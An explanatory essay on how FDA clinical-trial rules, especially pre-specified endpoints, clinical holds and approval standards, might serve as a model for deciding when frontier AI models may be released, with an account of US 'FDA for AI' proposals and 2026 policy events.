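# Pre-specified clinical trial endpoints as a model for deciding when to release frontier AI

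## Drug trials, frontier AI releases and the proposal to link them

Before a company can sell a new medicine in the United States, it has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and works. Most of the evidence comes from clinical trials, which are experiments on volunteers and patients. Researchers write down before a trial what they will measure, how they will analyse it and what result will count as success. The outcome they measure is called an endpoint. In a cancer trial, it might be survival one year after the start of treatment.

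In the United States, AI developers don't need approval from any federal agency before selling a new model, however capable it is. Since the late 2010s, a number of computer scientists, policy researchers and officials have argued that the most powerful models should first go through something like drug approval, an idea known as "FDA for AI". The name covers several different arrangements, because drug regulation combines practices that developed over decades, and a proposer can adopt one without the others.

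### How a drug reaches patients

Chemists and biologists first look in the laboratory for a compound that acts on some step of a disease. They then test it in animals to check for signs of poisoning and make a first estimate of the dose. If the results look acceptable, the sponsor (the company or institution that runs the trials and later applies for approval) submits its plan for human testing to the FDA.

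Testing a drug in people usually takes three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small number of people, often healthy volunteers. It examines how the body handles the drug and which side effects appear as the dose goes up. In Phase 2, the sponsor gives the drug to patients with the disease and looks for the first signs of an effect. Phase 3 aims to confirm that effect in many more patients, usually at many hospitals, and normally compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The sponsor then applies for approval. If the FDA grants it, surveillance continues after the drug is on sale, because a rare side effect may only show up once very large numbers of people take the drug.

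Most drugs that enter human testing fail, and the path to market can take many years, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026). A compound that looked excellent on a computer may miss its target in the body, work only in a narrow group of patients, or have a dangerous side effect. Patients differ in age, genes, diet and earlier treatment, and nobody can yet predict the combined effect of these differences without testing the drug on people.

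Suppose a sponsor is testing a drug for heart failure. Its primary endpoint, the one outcome that decides whether the trial succeeds or fails, might be the share of patients who die or are admitted to hospital with heart failure within two years. Before anyone sees the data, the sponsor writes down this endpoint and how it will decide whether a difference between the two groups is more than chance. Statisticians call this pre-specification. If the drug makes no difference to deaths or admissions but patients report sleeping better, the trial has failed. The sponsor may run another trial to check the sleep result, but it may not make sleep the primary endpoint of this one after the fact.

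### The laws of 1938 and 1962

The duty to get drugs approved came out of a mass poisoning. In the summer of 1937 Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company, developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common drug against strep infections. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts that the company's laboratory checked the elixir's flavour, appearance and fragrance, and that the company then sent 633 crates of it around the country, mainly for children with strep throat. The elixir contained diethylene glycol, a deadly compound used in antifreeze. Nobody tested it for toxicity until about a month later, when doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths and an American Medical Association laboratory examined it. More than 100 people died, and the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the remaining 234 gallons.

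Basic safety testing would have exposed the poison, according to Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, but no law at the time required any. The following year, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required firms to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Salvador describes two large gaps in the Act. The FDA had only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and it had no power to run or verify tests of whether a drug worked.

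Congress closed these gaps only after a second disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects when women took it during pregnancy. Most cases were abroad, though Salvador's account includes 17 in the United States. The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 gave the FDA 180 days to refuse a drug and introduced clinical trials for effectiveness as well as safety.

From 1938 to 1962, American law required drugs to be approved before sale but did not require proof of benefit. People who propose an "FDA for AI" rarely say whether they mean the FDA of 1938, which could ask whether a product was poisonous, or the FDA of 1962, which could also ask for a controlled experiment with a stated result.

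### How a frontier model reaches the public

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Its developer first trains a large neural network on enormous amounts of text, computer code and other data, mostly to predict what comes next. Further training rewards the kinds of answer and behaviour the developer wants, which turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and can carry out long tasks.

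After training, and increasingly during it, the developer runs evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Many measure ordinary skills, such as mathematics or programming. Others test for risks. A dangerous-capability evaluation, for example, tests whether the model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network or guiding an amateur through making a pathogen. Some developers tie these tests to a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which they must add safeguards or hold the model back.

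As safeguards, a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, screen questions and answers with filters, watch accounts for misuse, or restrict who may use the model. It can limit release to its own staff, a few partners, or anyone who pays for online access, or it can publish the model as a downloadable file, which nobody can recall. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software. It gave access to only a handful of partner companies, according to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order*.

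By May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the US Commerce Department, had carried out 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) used in November.

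The two paths are only loosely alike, in that both move from early work to tests, then to gradually wider access, then to monitoring. Each phase of a drug's development gives the drug to more people to answer a question that the previous phase could not. Most tests of a model before release involve no members of the public; staff, contractors and automated programs give the model tasks and score its responses. A developer can also keep changing a model up to and after release, whereas a drug is the same molecule in Phase 3 as it was in Phase 1.

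### The history of "an FDA for AI"

The comparison predates the current generation of models. Andrew Tutt's 2017 law review article *An FDA for Algorithms* argued for a federal agency that would approve certain algorithms before they went on the market. In 2019, Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in Wired that AI algorithms need FDA-style drug trials.

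The idea reached Congress in 2023. Salvador lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation among the public supporters of "approval regulation", and cites US Senate records, including the Judiciary Committee's hearings that year. Under approval regulation, a firm may not market a product, and in some cases may not even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that show it is safe. This covers aircraft as well as drugs, so a witness who favoured approval regulation was not necessarily asking for clinical trials.

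In *Safe before sale*, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute in December 2023, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop examined in detail what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. They interviewed 20 experts and compared foundation models, the general models on which other firms build their products, with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest-risk category. They concluded that the models were at least as complex and more novel, and that their risks were potentially as severe. They proposed requiring approval before a foundation model goes on the market and again before it is used in high-risk areas, with compulsory third-party audits and the burden of proof on the developer. They also noted problems with applying the FDA's approach to AI. Compliance is expensive and could favour large incumbents, and regulators would depend on the industry for expertise. The FDA also mostly judges safety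 and efficacy in narrow contexts, while foundation models have no single context of use.

In late 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, gathered specialists on the FDA and on AI policy, who did not always agree with one another. It published their main points in a memo the next year. The memo calls "FDA for AI" a "blunt metaphor" and recommends looking at particular FDA powers instead. It ranks approval before sale as potentially the most powerful of these, because a company that wants to enter a market has a strong reason to cooperate, whereas the FDA's record after a drug is on sale is much weaker. The memo considers FDA-style regulation best suited to finished applications with a definite use. For the underlying foundation models, it suggests that financial regulation, which addresses systemic risk, may be the better parallel.

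Salvador's own scheme, from August 2024, is the most detailed about procedure and draws mainly on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types. It covers any model whose training would use computing power above a high threshold. The developer must get authorisation before training begins, which requires submitting a timeline, estimates of how the model's abilities will grow, and safety and security measures that the regulator can verify. During training, which is monitored, the regulator lists the requirements for legal deployment and the developer plans a set of experiments to meet each one. The developer runs the experiments after training, and if the results satisfy the requirements, the regulator issues a document that sets the conditions of use.

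For a few weeks in 2026, the United States seemed to be adopting a policy like this. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on television that the White House was studying an executive order prompted by models such as Mythos. Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that future models would be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The White House began to retreat the next day, when its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, posted on social media to reassure the industry, according to Raw Story's *Top White House official forced to clean up mess* (2026).

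The order being drafted at the time was already far from Hassett's description. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, describes a leaked draft that set out a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to certain models for 90 days before launch. A clause stated that the order should not be read as creating mandatory licensing. President Trump still called off the signing on 21 May, saying the order could have been a "blocker" in the race with China. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, played a key role in lobbying against it. Görgen, citing the Washington Post, adds Elon Musk.

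On 2 June Trump signed an order that set up a framework for the government to vet the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, Fortune (2026) reported. In a post reproduced in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), Sacks answered the worry that the order might grow into an "FDA for AI" by pointing out that it expressly forbids new licensing. A month later Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House adviser on AI, told the Financial Times that "There will not be an FDA for AI". But PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) notes that only weeks before, the same government had forced Anthropic to pull the latest version of Mythos and had paused the launch of an OpenAI model, so it had already stopped releases without a licensing system. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top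 AI Models* (2026) reports that by 20 July the administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input, modelled on FINRA, the body through which American securities brokers police themselves.

The drug comparison came back in October, when Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, appeared on the podcast Smart Girl Dumb Questions. According to *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), on the Chinese portal 凤凰网 (ifeng), he said that nobody can just make a new drug and put it on the market. The maker has to convince the FDA, which he said costs around a billion dollars, and he said AI companies should face at least that much. According to *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), on the business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), he had come across the idea at a closed briefing for US senators and did not want AI development to stop. He compared regulation to a steering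 wheel more than to a brake. Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, asked what it would take to get approval.

### Approval, stages and criteria

Shibu's question is a good one because a demand for approval does not answer it. The proposers borrow up to three things from drug regulation, each of which can exist without the others.

Nearly all proposals to regulate AI like drugs borrow the requirement for approval before sale. This requirement moves the burden of proof from the public to the developer and lets the regulator decide when it has the most leverage over the developer. But it does not settle what the developer has to prove. "Proven safe" could mean that a model scored below a stated threshold on a stated test, or that an official read the file and felt comfortable.

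Progress in stages means that a product reaches more people only as evidence about it accumulates. Stein and Dunlop's gates and Salvador's authorisation before training are both examples. A developer can also proceed in stages without a regulator, as Anthropic did when it confined Mythos to a few partners.

A pre-specified endpoint sets out, before the test, which result would allow release and which would prevent it. This is separate from whether a regulator can block release. A regulator with a veto over every product can still decide each case on impressions, and a developer can publish a strict threshold in a country with no regulator. Of the proposals since 2023, Salvador's comes closest to a trial protocol, although it is modelled on aviation. It calls for the requirements, and the experiments for each, to be written down before anyone runs the tests that count. Stein and Dunlop note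 that drug and device makers test under a protocol they have agreed with the FDA, but their recommendations for AI are mostly about gates, audits and disclosure. Neither Hassett's remark nor the 90 days of early access in the draft order included a criterion.

This neglect may have a reason. AI Now's memo warns that for a foundation model it could prove intractable to identify "in advance the universe of possible harms". Salvador lists five major challenges to the scheme, including two closely related ones, which are writing a specific, testable and complete list of requirements and finding reliable experiments for each item. A drug trial can use a very short list because it tests one product for one disease in one kind of patient. The hard part of the analogy is whether anyone can write a list for a frontier model that is short enough to test but still worth passing. An approval agency would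 face this problem from the start.

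## What the FDA decides between trial phases and at approval

The FDA approves a drug once, after the last of three trial phases. Before then, it can stop a trial and advise on the next one, but the sponsor decides whether to continue. A regulator has to find a reason to stop a test, but it can withhold approval of a product until the developer makes the case for it.

### The 30-day rule

Federal law normally bars a company from shipping an unapproved drug, even to a hospital that wants to test it. A sponsor gets an exemption by sending the FDA an investigational new drug application (IND), which sets out what the sponsor knows about the drug and the trials it plans to run. eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* reproduces the rules, Part 312 of the federal drug regulations, as of June 2026. An IND takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, or earlier if the agency clears the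 trial sooner, unless the agency orders a halt. If the FDA does not respond within the 30 days, doctors may start giving the drug to volunteers.

The one exception is emergency trials that enrol patients who cannot consent, for example because they are unconscious. These trials may not start until the FDA authorises them in writing.

The sponsor may not have to wait for the FDA before starting later trials, because one IND can cover several phases. To add a new trial to an IND already in effect, the sponsor must send the FDA the protocol (the written plan of the trial), but it needs approval only from an institutional review board, a committee that protects the people who take part in research. The sponsor can submit the protocol and get the board's approval in either order, and the trial may begin once it has done both. A company that already has the board's approval could therefore start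 Phase 3 on the day it submits the protocol.

### Clinical holds

The FDA's main power during testing is the clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends a running one. Under a hold, no new participants may receive the drug. Patients already taking it should stop, unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

The agency needs a reason from a list, and the list depends on the phase. It can hold a Phase 1 trial if:

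- participants face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury;
- the doctors running the trial lack the training or experience for it;
- the brochure that informs those doctors about the drug is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete;
- the application contains too little information to assess the risks; or
- the trial concerns a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and it shuts out men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or offspring.

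All of these apply in Phases 2 and 3 too, when the FDA can also hold a trial whose plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". In Phase 1 the agency concentrates on the participants' safety, and from Phase 2 on it also looks at whether the trial could produce data good enough to support an approval.

The FDA needs much more than a disappointing result in the previous phase to stop testing because a drug doesn't work. It can propose to terminate an IND in Phase 2 or 3 if there is "convincing evidence" that the drug is ineffective for the purpose under study. The sponsor then has 30 days to respond and can later ask for a hearing. The FDA can also hold a loosely designed study if well-controlled trials have already strongly suggested that the drug is ineffective. The burden of proof is on the FDA in both cases and shifts at approval to the sponsor, which must then show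 that the drug works.

Once a hold is in place, the sponsor has to correct the problem or otherwise satisfy the FDA, which has 30 days to answer the sponsor's complete response. If the FDA misses that deadline, the trial still can't resume until the agency notifies the sponsor that the hold is over.

Before ordering a clinical hold, the FDA must try to resolve the problem with the sponsor, unless patients are in immediate and serious danger. In older guidance, the FDA reported that discussion can resolve most potential holds, particularly those about inadequate monitoring of patients. In June 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a pilot programme in which sponsors would prepare applications for first-in-human trials with a qualified research institution, partly to minimise the need for holds.

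The FDA needs to know what is happening in a trial to decide whether to stop it, so sponsors must report any unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused within seven days of learning of it. They must report other serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days of deciding that they qualify for reporting. A sponsor that itself concludes that its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk must end the trials concerned within five working days.

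### A safety gate inside Phase 1

A Phase 1 trial involves smaller decisions about whether to raise the dose. The sponsor usually writes a rule for these decisions into the protocol, and exceeding the doses in the protocol requires an amendment. The best-known rule, 3+3, comes from cancer research.

Doctors give a dose to three patients and watch for dose-limiting toxicity, a side effect that the protocol defines in advance as too severe to accept. If none of the three has it, the next group gets a higher dose. If two or three have it, the dose goes no higher. If exactly one has it, three more patients receive the same dose, and the dose increases only if none of these three has it.

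Let *p* be the true share of patients in whom this dose causes such a side effect. The chance that the first three patients are all free of it is (1 − p)³. The chance that exactly one of the three has it is 3p(1 − p)², and the chance that the next three are then all free of it is again (1 − p)³. Adding the two routes to a higher dose gives

P(higher dose) = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵

If the dose harms 10% of patients, the trial moves up to the next dose about 91% of the time. This falls to about 49% if the dose harms 30% of patients, and to about 17% if it harms 50%.

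So the rule fails to stop about one time in six at a dose that seriously harms half the people who take it. It stops only about half the time at a dose that harms 30%, and it stops unnecessarily about 9% of the time at a dose that harms only 10%. Repeating the rule at each dose helps. If three successive doses harm 10%, 30% and 50% of patients, the trial has about an 8% chance of continuing past all three.

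The weakness comes from the small number of patients. If a dose seriously harms none of three patients, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 63% by the usual 95% standard. A dose that causes a severe reaction in one patient in a hundred passes the rule 99.9% of the time. Phase 1 as a whole generally involves 20 to 80 people, and even if 80 people took the drug, the chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand reaction would be only about 8%. Raising that chance to 95% would take roughly 3,000 people on the drug. Phase 3 usually has between several hundred and several thousand participants, some of whom don't get the drug, so it can miss such a reaction too.

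Fixing the rule beforehand keeps an eager research team from explaining away two bad reactions and carrying on, but it doesn't make the test more sensitive. A dangerous AI model could pass an equally exact release threshold if the testers made too few attempts to elicit the behaviour they were testing for.

### The sponsor's decision to go on

After each phase, the sponsor looks at the results, the cost of the next phase and the likely market, and decides whether to continue. Most drugs that drop out do so at these points. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), an analysis for the data company Citeline, covers 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023, counting each pairing of a drug with a disease as one programme. The table compares its success rates with approximate rates for 2011 to 2020, from an earlier edition that Citeline produced with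 the industry association BIO. The last column applies the newer rates to 1,000 programmes that enter Phase 1.

| Step | 2011–2020 | 2014–2023 | Programmes left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 to Phase 2 | 52% | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase 2 to Phase 3 | 29% | 28.0% | 132 |
| Phase 3 to application | 58% | 55.0% | 73 |
| Application to approval | 91% | 91.8% | 67 |

Of the roughly 930 programmes that never reach the market, only about six get as far as an application to the FDA. Sponsors know what the FDA will ask for, and few will pay for an application they expect it to reject, so the small number doesn't mean the agency is lenient. The approval standard affects decisions that companies make years earlier, without the agency having to refuse anything.

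The rates also don't measure the share of drugs that work, because a programme counts as a failure whether the drug was toxic, had no effect, or worked about as well as an earlier rival. Chancellor names lack of market potential as a leading cause of discontinuation, and says that in cancer, where many companies pursue similar drugs, only the most distinctive have reasonable commercial prospects.

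Commercial strategy can also change the rates over time. More than 75% of programmes passed Phase 1 in 2006–2008, but fewer than 40% did in 2021–2023. Chancellor's explanation is that companies used to treat Phase 1 as a safety check on healthy volunteers, but now increasingly enrol patients and look for early signs of benefit so they can drop weak candidates before the expensive trials. If so, much of the fall reflects stricter selection by companies and is not evidence that new drugs have become more toxic or that the FDA has become harder to satisfy.

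### Advice and agreements before Phase 3

The most expensive decision is whether to start Phase 3, and a sponsor can ask to meet with the FDA before making it. At this end-of-Phase-2 meeting, they discuss whether it is safe to proceed, whether the Phase 3 plan is sound and what else an application will need. The sponsor sends its protocols at least a month ahead. Under the regulations, the meeting is not meant to delay Phase 3. The sponsor can ignore the FDA's advice, because advice given during testing is not binding unless it comes with a clinical hold.

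A company that ignores the advice takes a large commercial risk, since the same agency will later judge its application. The FDA records any agreements in the minutes, and if the company then runs its trials as agreed, the agency must presume that the trials' aims and design are good enough for approval, unless there is a significant scientific development.

A sponsor that wants a firmer commitment can request a special protocol assessment, which FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment Guidance for Industry* (2018) describes as a process for reaching agreement on the design and size of certain trials. If the FDA doesn't agree to the design or size, it sends a "No Agreement" letter. According to CenterWatch's *FDA Releases Final Guidance for Special Protocol Assessments*, the sponsor can then start the trial anyway, hold off and answer the objections in writing, or ask for a meeting.

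If the FDA does agree, it has little room to change its mind. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* cites the statute, which lets the agency back out only over "a substantial scientific issue" essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness. CenterWatch adds that the issue must have come to light after the trial began. It could be new data that cast doubt on the agreed endpoint, or a new safety concern. By 2018 the FDA had rescinded fewer than 1% of the more than 1,000 agreements it had made since 1997. Sponsors still have reason to worry, because a company that loses its agreement may already be years into the trial. FDA Law Blog points out that each withdrawal makes the process less valuable to other sponsors, particularly when the study is complete or nearly so.

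The agreement covers only the trial's design. It doesn't excuse a drug that fails the trial, and a drug that succeeds must still pass a review of its risks. Even so, this is the part of drug regulation closest to what an AI developer might want from a pre-specified release test. The developer would learn before running the test what kind of result the regulator would accept, and the regulator could not demand something different later without a new scientific reason.

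### Substantial evidence

At approval the sponsor can no longer rely on the FDA's silence. The drug stays off the market until the sponsor supplies the "substantial evidence" of effectiveness that the statute requires. *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance the FDA published in June, quotes the definition in section 355(d) of Title 21 of the US Code. The evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, and it must allow such experts to conclude, fairly and responsibly, that the drug will have the effect its maker claims when people use it as the label directs.

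Section 314.126 of the FDA's regulations sets out what makes a trial adequate and well controlled. The trial needs a suitable comparison, such as a group on placebo, and a way of assigning patients to treatments that doesn't favour one side, usually random assignment. It also needs a well-defined and reliable measure of how patients respond, a sound method of analysis, and safeguards against bias, such as keeping patients and doctors from knowing who has received the drug. These requirements are meant to separate the drug's effect from other things that can make patients seem better, such as natural recovery, the placebo effect and observers seeing the improvement they hope for.

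A well-planned trial can still run into problems once it is under way. The FDA's draft gives the example of a drug whose side effects let patients know they are taking it. If the endpoint is how far patients can walk in six minutes, those who know they have the real drug may try harder, and the trial may no longer count as adequate and well controlled.

The definition sets no numerical threshold. By convention, trials commonly use one that an ineffective drug would pass by chance 2.5% of the time, but the FDA can still reject a drug that meets it. The FDA must also judge the effect large enough to matter to patients, because a very large trial can detect a difference too small for anyone to notice. Finally, it must find the drug safe. Because every drug has adverse effects, "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks under the conditions of use on the label. The more dangerous the drug,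 the larger and more certain its benefit may have to be.

### One trial or two

The statute refers to "investigations" in the plural, and for decades the FDA usually expected two successful pivotal trials, the large trials on which an application rests. Since 1997 the law has also allowed it to accept one such trial together with "confirmatory evidence" from elsewhere. In February 2026 the head of the FDA's biologics centre and the FDA commissioner announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that this alternative would become the norm.

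Prasad and Makary gave the statistical case for requiring two trials before arguing against it. If a company tests a substance that does nothing, one trial will wrongly show a benefit about 250 times in 10,000. Two independent trials will both do so about six times in 10,000, because 0.025 × 0.025 is 0.000625. But they argued that a second trial mainly protects against developers who test substances with almost no prior promise. Modern developers usually know how a drug is supposed to act and can check whether it acts that way in the body. A second pivotal trial costs an estimated $30 million to $150 million and can take years. It also adds little if both trials use an outdated comparison treatment or a dubious endpoint. Prasad and Makary kept the option of asking for more trials when a drug's mechanism is vague, the outcome is short-term or a surrogate, or the first trial has some weakness.

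The June draft guidance adds detail to the announced policy and describes two ways to qualify with one trial. A sponsor can pair an ordinary well-controlled trial with strong support from other trials, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or of approved drugs in the same class. Or it can run a single "highly persuasive" trial, typically with an endpoint like death or irreversible illness, and use its early-phase data as the supporting evidence. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) stresses that the draft does not change the statute or regulations, but finds that it may shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial. The draft does not bind the agency or anyone else, and the FDA invited comments on it until 22 September.

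In practice the change is smaller than the announcement suggested. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued the studies behind every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that since 2017 the most common number of studies per approval has been one. BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 had a single pivotal trial. Kaplan worries that approvals now rest on weaker evidence. The former FDA officials who spoke to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

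Whether one trial is enough depends heavily on how many of the drugs going into trials actually work, as the draft guidance recognises. Take 1,000 drugs, each tested in one pivotal trial that detects a working drug 90% of the time and passes a useless one 2.5% of the time. If half the drugs work, 450 of them succeed along with about 12 useless ones, so fewer than 3% of the successes are false. If only 5% work, 45 of them succeed along with about 24 useless ones, and roughly a third of the successes are false. Requiring a second trial in that case would bring the false share down to between 1% and 2%. (All of this assumes a single outcome chosen in advance. A trial that can pick its winner from several outcomes will be wrong more often.)

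Citeline's figures give Prasad and Makary some support. Since 55% of programmes get through Phase 3, a typical drug entering it probably has about an even chance of working, and at those odds one good trial is fairly reliable. But Chancellor lists Alzheimer's disease among the conditions with extremely poor success rates, and a single positive trial there deserves much more suspicion. According to the draft, the usual 2.5% threshold may not be strict enough for a single trial when the odds beforehand are low, for instance because scientists don't understand the disease or the drug's mechanism well. The draft also lets the FDA accept a weaker result if there is already good reason to expect an effect.

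### Vetoes and demands for proof

The gates differ most clearly in what happens if the FDA does not act. At the start of a trial, the sponsor can proceed unless the FDA blocks it for one of a list of set reasons. The IND therefore gives the agency a veto, and the clinical hold extends that veto to every later trial. The FDA cannot block anything through the end-of-Phase-2 meeting or the special protocol assessment, but the sponsor learns a good deal from them about what will count later. Approval is the only gate where the product is held back if the FDA does not act, and where the sponsor has to prove that the drug works.

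The United States can rely on only a veto during testing partly because so few people are at risk. While a drug is under an IND, the sponsor may not sell it commercially or advertise it as safe or effective. Investigators give it only to participants under their own or a colleague's supervision, and the FDA hears of unexpected deaths within days. The law requires proof at approval, when most of these limits are removed.

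The month of government vetting in the White House's June 2026 order on AI looks more like the 30-day rule for INDs than like drug approval. But after the 30 days, a few dozen volunteers start taking a drug under medical supervision, whereas after the month of vetting, a developer may open its model to the general public. In drug law, a step of that size comes after Phase 3 and requires the FDA's approval.

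## Why trial endpoints are fixed before the data arrive

The usual 2.5% limit on false successes holds only if the sponsor chooses which outcome to test before it sees the results. Doctors in a large trial record deaths, hospital admissions, blood tests, symptoms and side effects, often at several visits, and a statistician can compare the two groups on any of them. Even if the drug does nothing, a few of these comparisons will probably favour it by chance. A sponsor that could choose among them afterwards would often find one that looked like success.

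Naming an outcome in advance removes only part of the sponsor's freedom to adjust the analysis after seeing the data. The sponsor also has to settle beforehand which patients it will count, when it will measure them, what it will compare them with and how it will calculate the result.

### The parts of an endpoint

Regulators and drug companies agree on common standards for trials through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). According to the ICH's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), "mortality" on its own is too vague to serve as a primary endpoint. One team might compare the shares of patients alive after two years, and another how long patients survived during those two years. If a drug delayed many deaths from the third month to the twentieth, only the second comparison would show a benefit.

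Take again the heart-failure drug whose primary endpoint was death or admission to hospital within two years. A complete version might look like this:

| Part | Heart-failure trial |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults who spent time in hospital with heart failure during the past year |
| Variable | Death from any cause, or admission to hospital for heart failure |
| Time of measurement | The two years after random assignment |
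| Comparison | The drug plus usual care, against a placebo plus usual care |
| Events along the way | Patients who stop taking their tablets still count in their original group |
| Statistical analysis | The difference between the groups in the share of patients who die or go into hospital, with a stated method for patients who lose contact with the trial |
| Criterion of success | A lower share on the drug, by a margin that a useless drug would reach less than 2.5% of the time |
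| Consequence | If the drug meets the criterion, the sponsor can use the trial to support approval; otherwise the trial has failed |

Most of the upper rows are parts of the estimand, statisticians' term for a precise description of the effect a trial sets out to estimate. *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), an ICH addendum adopted by the FDA, recommends that sponsors define the estimand first and design the trial around it. The last row comes from drug law. The FDA may already have agreed to the design in a special protocol assessment.

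The choice made in the row on events along the way can decide a trial's result. In a hypothetical painkiller trial with 100 patients in each group, all patients may take a standard painkiller as a backup. After four weeks, 40 patients in each group report relief. Of these, 10 in the drug group and 30 in the placebo group took the backup. If the team counts all relief, with or without the backup, the result is 40 against 40 and the new drug shows no benefit over placebo. If it counts use of the backup as a failure, the result is 30 against 10 and the new drug looks much better than placebo.

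The team could also ask how much pain the patients would have had with no backup available, which would require estimating something nobody observed. The FDA accepts that different questions suit different settings, but it is wary of some hypothetical ones. For instance, asking how well a drug would have worked if patients who stopped because of side effects had kept taking it may have little bearing on real treatment.

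### Protocol, analysis plan and registry

Researchers record these choices in up to three places. The first is the protocol, which the team writes before the trial begins. It contains the primary endpoint, the reasons for choosing it and the main features of the analysis.

The statistical analysis plan describes the protocol's analysis in technical detail, for example how to treat missing values. ICH allows the team to finish the plan after the protocol, and even to revise it after checking the pooled data for errors and gaps. But the team must complete it before breaking the blind, when people learn which patients received the drug. ICH also asks for a formal record of when the team completed the plan and when it broke the blind. So the primary endpoint is fixed before the data arrive, but the team can settle some details of the analysis later, while the data are still blinded. Once the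 blind is broken, ICH considers redefining the primary endpoint almost always unacceptable.

Outsiders often can't read either document while a trial is under way. A public registry gives them a dated summary, including the primary and secondary outcomes, to compare later with the published results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) traces the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, to a 1997 law that required registration of trials in serious or life-threatening diseases. In 2007 the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act extended the requirement to most drug trials after Phase 1, whatever the disease. By then, many leading medical journals already required registration for publication.

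### The arithmetic of choosing afterwards

Suppose a drug has no effect on anything, and a team tests it on 20 independent outcomes at the conventional 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The conventional 5% threshold covers differences in both directions, so half of the false findings would make the drug look harmful. If the team cares only about apparent benefits, each test has a 2.5% chance of falsely showing one, and the chance that at least one of 20 tests does so is about 40%. Outcomes in a real trial also tend to move together, since a patient who has fewer heart attacks will probably spend fewer days in hospital. This lowers the figure further, but it is still far above 2.5%.

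A single primary endpoint solves the problem by making the trial's success depend on one test. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2017 draft, finalised in 2022) classes all other outcomes as secondary or exploratory. A sponsor can use secondary endpoints to show further effects once the drug has succeeded on the primary one. Exploratory endpoints can suggest ideas for the next trial.

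Trials for some diseases need more than one primary endpoint. If success on any one of them would be enough for the trial to succeed, the sponsor has to correct for the extra chances of a false finding. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With 20 outcomes, each has to pass at 0.25% instead of 5%, which keeps the overall chance of a false finding just under 5%. At this stricter level, the sponsor needs about three quarters more patients to keep a 90% chance of detecting a real effect on a given outcome.

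The team can keep the full 5% level for each test by putting the outcomes in a fixed order and testing each one only if all the earlier ones succeeded. To make any false claim, it would need a positive result on the first outcome in the list that the drug doesn't affect, and that test has only a 5% chance of producing one. But if the first outcome fails, the team can't claim an effect on any of the others, however impressive those results look.

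No correction for multiple testing is needed if the drug must succeed on every primary endpoint, because extra tests then make a false success less likely. The extra tests also make an effective drug more likely to fail. If a drug has a 90% chance of passing each of two independent tests, it has only an 81% chance of passing both.

### Stopping early

A team can also get extra chances of a positive result by testing the same outcome repeatedly as patients' results come in. If it tests a useless drug at the 5% level at five equally spaced points, and stops as soon as it finds a difference, the chance of a false finding rises to about 14%. This chance is lower than the 23% for five independent outcomes because each test includes all the data from the earlier ones.

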